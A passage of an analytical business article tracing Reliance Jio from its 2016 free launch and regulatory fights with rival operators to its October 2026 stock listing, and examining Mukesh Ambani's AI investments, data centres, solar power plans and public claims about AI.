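The Rs 149 plan was mainly for phone calls, with a little data added. An analyst told The Hindu that rivals already matched most of the mid-range and expensive plans in some form, and others expected people to keep a second SIM card for calls. But the free period gave people a reason to try Jio before they compared prices. At the next annual meeting, Ambani said that more than 100 million customers had signed up in under 170 days, or by late February 2017 (Business Today, 2017). None of them had needed to pay by then, because Jio had extended the free service to the end of March.

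### What a gigabyte costs now

From July to September 2026, Jio earned an average of Rs 218.8 a month per user, and the average user consumed 44.2 gigabytes a month, according to an ANI report in the Milwaukee Sun. That works out to Rs 4.95 a gigabyte, about 98% below the Rs 250 that Ambani quoted in 2016 and 90% below his own price of Rs 50.

The comparison is rough. The Rs 250 was the advertised price of a data pack that Ambani chose, while the Rs 4.95 is an average of what Jio actually earned. Jio's revenue per user also includes calls and home broadband, and broadband households use far more data than phone users. The revenue figure excludes the 18% tax that customers pay, whereas the 2016 prepaid prices included tax. Adjusting for inflation would make the fall larger. No reasonable adjustment comes close to closing a fifty-fold gap. Jio didn't cause all of the fall, since better equipment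 would have made data cheaper anyway, but its rivals had shown little urgency about cutting prices before it arrived.

### Free offers and failed calls

Each side accused the other of unfair competition. At the launch, Ambani said that Jio customers had suffered more than 5 crore failed calls in the previous week because other operators had provided too few points of interconnection, the links that carry calls between networks. Airtel, Vodafone and Idea replied that free calling had produced a flood of one-way traffic. The flood was probably real, given TRAI's ten-to-one figure, but the three companies' licences still obliged them to connect Jio. In October 2016 TRAI recommended penalties of Rs 3,050 crore on them. The government issued the demands only in 2021, and the operators contested them.

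The older operators complained of predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive competitors out and then raising prices. TRAI limited promotional offers to 90 days. When Jio replaced its first free offer with another in December 2016, TRAI accepted the second as a new offer because its daily data allowance was smaller. But in April 2017 TRAI told Jio to withdraw a later offer of three more months of free benefits.

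Airtel also complained to the Competition Commission of India, which dismissed the case in June 2017. Indian law treats predatory pricing as an abuse only when a dominant company does it, and Jio had less than 7% of subscribers. The commission also rejected the argument that Reliance was abusing its strength in other industries by paying for Jio's losses, reasoning that any company entering a new market has to fund its entry somehow.

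TRAI wrote a similar test into its own rules in February 2018. According to NDTV, a price could be predatory only if the operator had a market share of over 30% and charged less than its average variable cost, the extra cost of supplying each unit. A price of zero is below any such cost, so only the 30% threshold protected Jio. The older operators said the rule favoured Jio, and the telecoms tribunal struck it down in December 2018. The tribunal suggested that TRAI could protect newcomers through specific exceptions, and gave Jio's free Welcome Offer as an example. TRAI appealed to the Supreme Court, according to BloombergQuint's *TRAI Moves Supreme Court Against Tribunal Order On Predatory Pricing*.

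It is reasonable to be lenient with newcomers, because almost every entrant has to lose money to win its first customers. But a market-share test works badly for an entrant with a parent as rich as Reliance. Such an entrant can afford to lose money until its rivals are weak, and it no longer needs to take losses by the time its share crosses 30%.

### The price of calling a rival

Jio gained more from changes to the termination charge, which operators pay for calls to other networks, than from any of these rulings. In September 2017 TRAI cut the charge from 14 paise a minute to 6, and said it would abolish it from January 2020. TRAI calculated the new rate by estimating how much an average operator would save if it stopped receiving calls from other networks, then dividing that by the number of minutes. Some operators wanted the charge to cover a share of their total network costs instead.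 TRAI answered that this would reward inefficiency, and that many of them had argued for the narrower method in 2008–09. BloombergQuint's *Reliance Jio Prevails Over Airtel As TRAI Cuts Call Connect Charges* says the cut hurt Airtel and helped Jio, but TRAI's argument holds up reasonably well on its own terms. TRAI found that the older operators charged more for calls to other networks than the termination charge could explain.

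TRAI had expected most calls to travel over 4G by 2020, but in 2019 about 70% of subscribers were still not using 4G, and the regulator moved to delay abolishing the termination charge. Jio had by then paid rivals almost Rs 13,500 crore in net charges. In October 2019 it began charging customers 6 paise a minute for calls to other networks. The company blamed the regulator's delay, but the charge broke Ambani's 2016 promise, which he had made without any condition about termination charges. The calls became free again on 1 January 2021, when the termination charge ended, as Reliance Jio's *IUC Regime for Domestic Voice Calls Comes to an End* (2020) announced.

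### The operators that disappeared

By 2019 the price war had left three major operators, Jio, Airtel and Vodafone Idea, as TechRadar's *Reliance Jio users will now have to start paying for calls* reports. The smaller, state-owned BSNL also survived. Vodafone's Indian business and Idea had merged in 2018. Airtel had taken over the Indian mobile businesses of Telenor and Tata, and Aircel had gone bankrupt.

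Anil Ambani's company, Reliance Communications, grew out of the Infocomm business that Mukesh had built and then lost in the family split. It closed most of its mobile service in late 2017 and entered insolvency proceedings in 2019. It was already deeply in debt when Jio launched, so Jio probably hastened the collapse more than caused it. In 2022 Jio bought Reliance Communications' tower and fibre subsidiary for about Rs 3,720 crore.

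TRAI's 2017 regulations give a measure of the change, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each circle, which is the sum of the squares of the operators' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal operators score 1,000. At the end of 2016 the circles scored between 1,432 and 2,282, equivalent to between four and seven equal operators. Three equal operators would score 3,333, and a small fourth one would lower that only slightly.

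Jio is only partly responsible for this concentration. India had more mobile operators than it could support, and in 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that they owed the government enormous sums in past fees. Vodafone Idea has survived partly because the government converted some of the fees it owed into shares, and by 2025 the government owned almost half the company.

The surviving operators have raised prices, as critics of predatory pricing would expect. Jio, Airtel and Vodafone Idea all did so within days of one another in 2019, 2021 and 2024. Yet Jio's revenue per gigabyte fell from about Rs 5.46 to Rs 4.95 in the year to September 2026, because usage grew faster than bills. Heavy users are clearly better off than they were in 2016. The benefit is less clear for people who mainly make calls, because they gain nothing from cheaper data and have fewer companies to choose from. So far, cheap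 data has been worth more to Indian customers than the competition they lost, but whether that continues depends heavily on Airtel remaining a strong rival and Vodafone Idea surviving.

### Outside investors and 5G

In April 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay Rs 43,574 crore ($5.7 billion) for 9.99% of Jio Platforms, the subsidiary Reliance created to hold Jio. That price valued the company at about Rs 4.36 lakh crore. Google followed in July with Rs 33,737 crore for 7.73%. Together with several private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and the chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm, the two companies invested about Rs 1.52 lakh crore for a third of Jio Platforms. Reliance kept control and used much of the money to reduce its debt.

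Jio began offering 5G in October 2022, after spending about Rs 88,000 crore on spectrum. It again avoided relying on an older network by building a separate 5G core, whereas Airtel first ran its 5G through its existing 4G core. By September 2026 Jio had 542.4 million subscribers, of whom 300 million used 5G on their phones, and 5G carried about 56% of its wireless traffic.

Jio also used its 5G network to deliver home broadband by radio, without laying a cable to each home. This service, AirFiber, had 15.1 million subscribers, about half of Jio's 30 million fixed broadband customers, and accounted for more than three-quarters of the new ones.

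### The October 2026 listing

Jio Platforms listed on the Indian stock exchanges on 28 October 2026, in what the company called India's largest share offering to date. It sold 27 crore new shares at Rs 1,119 each. *Jio Platforms shares debut at 21% premium to IPO price* (Mirza, 2026) reports the total as Rs 30,213 crore, which is the number of shares multiplied by the price. The company's figure is Rs 30,188 crore, perhaps because some buyers received a small discount. Either total is about a fifth of what Jio raised privately in 2020.

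Because the shares were new, the money went to Jio Platforms and not to Meta, Google or Reliance. Jio Platforms used Rs 27,500 crore, about 91% of the total, to repay foreign loans early. Jio had been deducting more interest from its profit since March 2026, when it began to treat its 5G network as a finished asset. Companies can add interest to the cost of an asset during construction, but they have to deduct any later interest from profit. Jio still made a profit of Rs 8,387 crore in July to September, 13.7% more than a year earlier.

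Institutions applied for about 70 times the Jio shares set aside for them, while small investors applied for only 2.72 times theirs. The shares opened 21% above the offer price. Jio passed Airtel to become India's second most valuable listed company after Reliance itself, and Reliance overtook Tata to become the most valuable business group, according to Business Today's *Jio listing* (2026). However, adding the values of Reliance and Jio counts much of Jio twice, because Reliance's share price already reflects its stake in Jio.

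Business Today's *Jio Platforms IPO* (2026) reports that this stake had also led the brokerage Nuvama to doubt in June that Reliance's shareholders would gain much. When investors can buy a subsidiary's shares directly, they often value the parent company's stake at less than its market price, a gap known as a holding-company discount.

Jio's shares ended their first week at about Rs 1,430, nearly 28% above the offer price, according to Varghese in *What Jio’s rise past Tata tells us*. In early December Jio was planning a 50-50 joint venture with the consultancy Accenture. The brokerage MOFSL estimated that it could earn $2–3 billion a year from the software that telecom companies use to run their networks and bill customers, according to Business Today's *Jio shares* (2026). Brokers were mostly optimistic. Jefferies set a target of Rs 1,660 for the shares, Citi Rs 1,605 and Goldman Sachs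 Rs 1,470. Business Today's *Jio Platforms shares* (2026) reports that the targets implied gains of up to 28%. If Jefferies' target was the highest, the shares were trading at about Rs 1,300, well above the offer price but below their first-week close.

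## Reliance's investment in AI and Ambani's public views on it, 2017 to 2026

Ambani's case for AI grew out of his earlier argument about data. At the India Mobile Congress in September 2017, a year after Jio's launch, he called data the new oil and added that India, which imports most of its crude, had plenty of data at home. The comparison is limited because any number of companies can use the same data, while oil is gone once it is burned. The advantage therefore depends on who has access to the data and the computers to process it.

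He went further at the Vibrant Gujarat investors' summit in January 2019, where he called for a movement against "data colonisation" and compared it with Gandhi's campaign against colonial rule. He said Indian data should belong to Indians, not to companies, especially foreign ones. Fifteen months later he agreed to sell a stake in Jio Platforms to Facebook, and then another to Google. The sales showed that he was willing to have foreign companies as partners, though they didn't plainly contradict his earlier position, because a minority stake doesn't give an investor access to customers' data.

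In August 2023 Ambani promised shareholders "AI to everyone, everywhere" and up to 2,000 megawatts of computing capacity. Companies measure AI data centres by the electricity they can draw, since the chips change every year or two. He repeated the promise in nearly the same words in June 2026, when the first of that capacity was still under construction.

### Reliance Intelligence and its partners

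Ambani launched Reliance Intelligence, a subsidiary for AI infrastructure and services, at Reliance's annual general meeting on 29 August 2025. In his speech, published in Firstpost's *Full text* (2025), he named AI, clean energy and genomics as fields in which India was uniquely placed to lead. He also announced partnerships with Google and Meta, according to Storyboard18's *Jio IPO, Reliance–Google–Meta partnerships* (2025).

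The agreement with Meta created a joint venture, owned 70% by Reliance and 30% by Meta, to sell AI tools to Indian companies. The venture uses Llama, a family of models that Meta lets others download and run on their own machines. Reliance also planned a gigawatt-scale (1,000 MW) data centre at Jamnagar with Google Cloud, running entirely on renewable power. Outlook Money quotes Jio's head of strategy, Anshuman Thakur, as saying that Reliance Intelligence would invest in the technology and sell it through Jio. Anyone who bought Jio shares in October 2026 therefore seems to own part of the sales channel, while Reliance pays for the data centres.

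Google also gave Jio customers on unlimited 5G plans 18 months of free access to Google AI Pro, its paid AI service. The offer resembles Jio's own free launch in 2016, except that Google owns the product and can set its price when the 18 months end.

### The argument of February 2026

Ambani made his fullest case for AI on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. FinTech BizNews' *AI Is Akshaya Patra, RIL To Invest Rs10 Tn* (2026) prints the whole speech. He compared AI to the Akshaya Patra, a vessel in the Mahabharata that never runs out of food, because he thinks AI could do something similar for knowledge and productivity. He said a world without poverty was "within sight, within reach".

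He then described two possible futures. In one, computing power is concentrated in rich countries, AI is expensive, and inequality grows between nations, within societies and across generations. In the other, AI is cheap and available to everybody. He argued that scarce and expensive computing, not a lack of talent or imagination, keeps India from the second future. He said that "India cannot afford to rent intelligence", so Reliance would build "sovereign compute", or capacity located in India and run by an Indian company. He also said Reliance would cut the price of intelligence as sharply as Jio had cut the price of data.

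The word "rent" weakens this argument, because an Indian hospital or software company that uses Reliance's data centres will also be renting, from Reliance. That may well be better for India than renting from an American company, but it only addresses the worry about concentration between countries. Within India, it would give the company that already has the most phone customers control of a great deal of computing. Ambani's answer to inequality within India is low prices, but Jio's record shows that low prices can coincide with a fall in the number of competitors.

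He also assumed that having the best model no longer matters very much, saying the contest had moved to who could build "the strongest ecosystem for speed and scale of usage". This view suits Reliance, which doesn't make a leading model. It is probably right for a farmer who wants a weather forecast explained in Marathi, but much less likely to be right for research or difficult engineering, where a better model can do work that a cheaper one can't.

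### Which costs Reliance controls

Jio bought much of its mobile network equipment abroad, so relying on imported chips doesn't in itself make AI different from mobile data. The bigger difference is how costs rise with usage. Once Jio had paid for its spectrum and towers, an extra gigabyte cost almost nothing until the network filled up. With AI, every answer takes up time on an expensive chip, and serving twice as many people at busy hours requires roughly twice as many chips.

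Reliance will make its own electricity, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. To illustrate with round numbers, a modern AI chip, with its share of the servers and cabling, might cost $50,000 and last five years, or $10,000 a year. If it draws 2 kilowatts day and night, it uses 17,520 kilowatt-hours a year, which at Rs 5 each comes to about $920. Halving the price of power would save $460 a year, or about 4% of the combined cost of the chip and its power.

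Most of the money goes to Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips Reliance is buying. In 2016 Jio's rivals earned high margins on data, so Jio could take their customers by accepting a lower one. In AI, Nvidia earns the highest margin, and Reliance has no obvious way to undercut it.

It might do much better than 4% in two areas. The first is keeping the chips busy. A chip that works 60% of the time produces answers at about half the cost of one that works 30% of the time, and demand from Jio's customers could provide the work. The second is language. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and models trained mainly on English tend to break Hindi or Tamil into more tokens per word, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. A model designed around Indian scripts would need less computing for the same sentence.

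Ambani aims to make AI "dramatically more affordable" by the end of the decade. That target is easy to meet because the price of using a model of any given ability has been falling steeply worldwide. A fair test would be whether Reliance then charges Indians much less for AI than Google or OpenAI does.

### The Rs 10 lakh crore pledge

In the same speech, Ambani said Jio and Reliance would invest Rs 10 lakh crore (about $105 billion at the exchange rate Reliance used in June) over seven years, starting in 2026. He called it "patient, disciplined, nation-building capital".

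The pledge averages Rs 1.43 lakh crore a year, about 1% less than Reliance's capital expenditure in the year to March 2026. Ambani told the June 2026 AGM that the group's capital expenditure that year was Rs 1,44,271 crore, according to the text in FinTech BizNews' *Reliance Intelligence Building AI Services In 22 Indian Languages* (2026). The annual average is also about one and a half times that year's net profit, but profit is a less useful comparison. Companies pay for new plant out of cash flow and borrowing, and profit is what remains after they deduct the wear on old plant.

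So Reliance could keep the promise by maintaining its present rate of investment across all its businesses for seven years. Ambani gave no breakdown between AI, energy and networks, and he didn't say that all the money was for AI, though the setting encouraged people to think so. He also listed solar power and computing built into Jio's network as parts of the AI plan, which suggests a broad definition. On 30 October 2026 the chief financial officer, V. Srikanth, told analysts that capital spending had been almost flat in recent quarters (Reliance Industries, *Webcast & Transcript*, 2026). AI could still be taking a growing share of that spending, because Jio has nearly finished building its 5G network.

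The pledge most likely covers much or all of the group's investment. If it were for AI alone, it would pay for about 2.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity, assuming a rough cost of $40 billion per gigawatt, including chips.

### What is under construction at Jamnagar

In February Ambani said more than 120 MW of capacity would come online at Jamnagar in the second half of 2026. His elder son, Akash, told shareholders it would start at the end of the year, according to Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026). Reliance said it was also deploying a first batch of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equivalent to more than 75,000 of the older H100s for inference (answering users' requests). The full 120 MW could support the equivalent of more than 200,000 H100s.

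When an analyst asked about data centre spending on 30 October 2026, Srikanth said that 44 MW would be finished in the next four to six months, which would be between late February and late April 2027. Reliance was thinking about "another 120-megawatt", but that would take some time. The 44 MW will probably house the first batch of chips, because 75,000 is three-eighths of 200,000 and three-eighths of 120 MW is 45 MW. If so, Reliance will deliver a bit over a third of what it promised for December, a few months late.

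Ambani's family and company have also described the project as one of the largest AI platforms under construction in the world. That description is hard to justify even at 120 MW, because OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was planned at ten times that size.

In June 2026 Reliance and Meta announced a larger agreement, under which Reliance will build and run a 168 MW data centre at Jamnagar and Meta will lease it. The centre is due within two years and will use desalinated seawater for cooling. According to the joint statement in The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026), it will serve Meta's global infrastructure, including its core business and its AI work. Srikanth said that an unnamed large cloud customer, presumably Meta, would pay for its own chips while Reliance supplied the building, electricity and telecoms. This is a sensible, fairly low-risk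 business in which Reliance acts more as a landlord and power company than as an AI company.

### Solar power for the data centres

The electricity is supposed to come from Kutch, a dry region of Gujarat where Reliance is developing solar farms and batteries across 550,000 acres. Ambani expects the finished project to generate over 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 3% of what India uses. That should eventually be more than enough for the two Jamnagar data centres, which have a combined capacity of 288 MW and would need about 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, excluding cooling.

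They also need power at night. Supplying 288 megawatts for 14 hours without sun takes about 4,000 megawatt-hours of storage. Reliance aims to install up to 150 megawatt-hours of batteries a day, and at that rate it would need less than a month to install all 4,000.

Reliance's solar project is still some way from full speed. The company makes solar panels at a 5,000-acre complex at Jamnagar, which had capacity for just over 6 gigawatts of panels a year by October 2026, with 20 gigawatts planned for early 2027. But when a J.P. Morgan analyst asked whether the company had begun to install panels at Kutch, the executive Karan Suri replied, "I will not say that the first module has gone". A year earlier, *RIL Q2* (Chaliawala, 2025) reported that the company expected Kutch to be generating power by September 2026.

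| Project | Earlier promise | Position on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First Jamnagar AI capacity | 120 MW by the end of 2026 | 44 MW due by about April 2027, another 120 MW later |
| Kutch solar farm | Generating between April and September 2026 | Grid connection due in early 2027 |
| Battery factory | First phase open in 2026 | Pack assembly in the first half of 2027, cells in the second |
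| New-energy earnings | Meaningful from the year to March 2027 | Starting in the year to March 2028 |

Delays of several months are ordinary for projects of this size, and Ambani admitted in June that the energy business had been harder to build than anyone could have planned for. His February claim of up to 10 gigawatts of "ready" surplus green power, anchored by solar in Kutch and Andhra Pradesh, now looks the least accurate. If the first data centre opens before Kutch is connected, it will need another source of power.

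The energy business has customers besides the data centres. Samsung C&T, a South Korean trading and construction company, has signed a $3 billion long-term contract to buy green ammonia from Reliance, which will make it with hydrogen, using renewable electricity to split the hydrogen from water.

### Services in 22 languages

Reliance plans AI services in 22 Indian languages, including a general assistant, a tutor, a health adviser, a guide for farmers and a tool for small shops. In February Ambani spoke of several of these as already under way. By June some had new names, and Reliance was still "building" them. *Reliance AGM 2026* (Yadav, 2026) also lists them as products the company plans to launch.

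Reliance's most original idea is an assistant inside the phone network. A customer would say "Hey Jio" during a call, and the assistant could transcribe the conversation, distinguish up to ten speakers, circulate a summary or book a taxi. It needs no app, so it could reach people who would never install one. Reliance promised it for later in 2026. The company said the assistant would join calls only with consent, but did not explain whether everyone on the call had to agree or just the person who asked for it.

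Akash Ambani said that Reliance was building AI directly in Indian languages, while global companies worked in English and translated afterwards. That is unfair to the global companies, whose models have handled the more widely spoken Indian languages directly for years. His claim could be true of the smaller languages, which have little text to train on. A company with Jio's reach could collect speech in those languages that nobody else has.

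### Sovereignty and the "co-architects"

Reliance's AI relies on foreign companies, which is an obvious objection to calling any of it sovereign. Nvidia designs the chips and has them made largely in Taiwan. Google supplies the assistant that Jio gives away, Meta supplies the model for business customers, and OpenAI supplies the conversational search on JioHotstar, Reliance's streaming service. The United States also controls exports of advanced chips. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have capped how many India could buy, but withdrew it that May before it took effect.

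Ambani anticipated the charge in his February speech, saying that Reliance would work with the best technology companies "not as importers of intelligence, but as co-architects of a new AI century". He also hoped that India would produce its own breakthroughs in chips and models. So far the agreements don't look much like that kind of partnership, though the joint venture with Meta comes closest. Nvidia sells to Reliance, Meta rents from it, and Google uses it to find customers.

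But some of what Reliance is doing does reduce this dependence. Chips already in Jamnagar will keep working if Washington later restricts exports, although they will be out of date in a few years. Llama is safer than Google's Gemini because Reliance can keep a copy and run it whatever Meta decides later. Data on an Indian company's servers in India is also harder for a foreign court to reach, and that might be worth paying for if the customer is a government department or a bank. The 168 MW centre does not reduce dependence, because its capacity is for Meta.

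Reliance's polyester plants also swapped one import for another. The company did end up with a large industry in India, and it took decades.

### What he has said about risk and jobs

The danger Ambani talks about most is that the power of AI will be concentrated. In his annual letter to shareholders, Reliance Industries' *Chairman and Managing Director's Statement*, dated 27 May 2026, he wrote that Reliance Intelligence existed so that this power would be "not concentrated, but democratised". He added that great opportunity carried great responsibility, but didn't say what Reliance would do differently. In February he had been slightly more specific, listing responsibility, security, trust and data residency (keeping Indians' data in India) as "core guarantees". At the June AGM, Reliance promised that the AI agent in its MyJio app would log every action and ask before making a payment.

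Ambani does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI, or that someone could use it to cause a catastrophe, in the February speech, the May letter or the June speech. The omission is notable because he wants to put AI into every phone call, clinic and government service in the country, though speeches to a government summit and to shareholders are a poor guide to a person's private worries. He did voice a smaller concern in early 2025, when he told graduating students in Gujarat to use AI as a tool but not to give up their own critical thinking.

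In February he promised, "We will prove that AI does not take away jobs," but he did not say how to judge whether he had succeeded. The early evidence from India is mixed. Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest software exporter, said in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, though its chief executive blamed mismatched skills rather than AI. That October the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, warned that employment in technology services could fall from at least 7.5 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031. It thought the right policies could instead create up to 4 million jobs.

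Reliance's own plans could also both add and remove jobs. Ambani expects the solar farm and the factories at Jamnagar to create 200,000 jobs, but those are energy jobs, many of them in construction. He also wants Jamnagar to become the world's first fully autonomous refinery, and the company is handing customer service to AI agents. Cheap AI may help small shopkeepers and farmers earn more, which would be a gain for employment in a country where most people work outside formal companies. But it would not help call-centre workers replaced by AI agents, and a promise that AI takes away no jobs has to cover them too.

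### The next generation

Akash Ambani, who has chaired Jio's telecom company since 2022, leads Reliance's technology businesses and presented much of the AI plan in June 2026. His twin sister, Isha, runs the consumer businesses, and their younger brother, Anant, runs energy. All three joined the Reliance board in October 2023 after a shareholder vote. Some proxy advisers, firms that advise large investors on how to vote, opposed Anant, then 28, because he had little experience, but he won about 93% of the vote.

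Shareholders also extended Mukesh Ambani's own term to April 2029, when he will turn 72. He told the 2026 AGM that he still provided "hands-on leadership" but that the handover of day-to-day management was "almost complete". He has prepared for succession far more than his father did, and has said repeatedly that his three children will keep Reliance intact. However, job titles don't settle who will own the family's stake, just as they didn't in 2002. The AI business would be especially awkward to divide, because Akash's data centres are meant to run on Anant's electricity.
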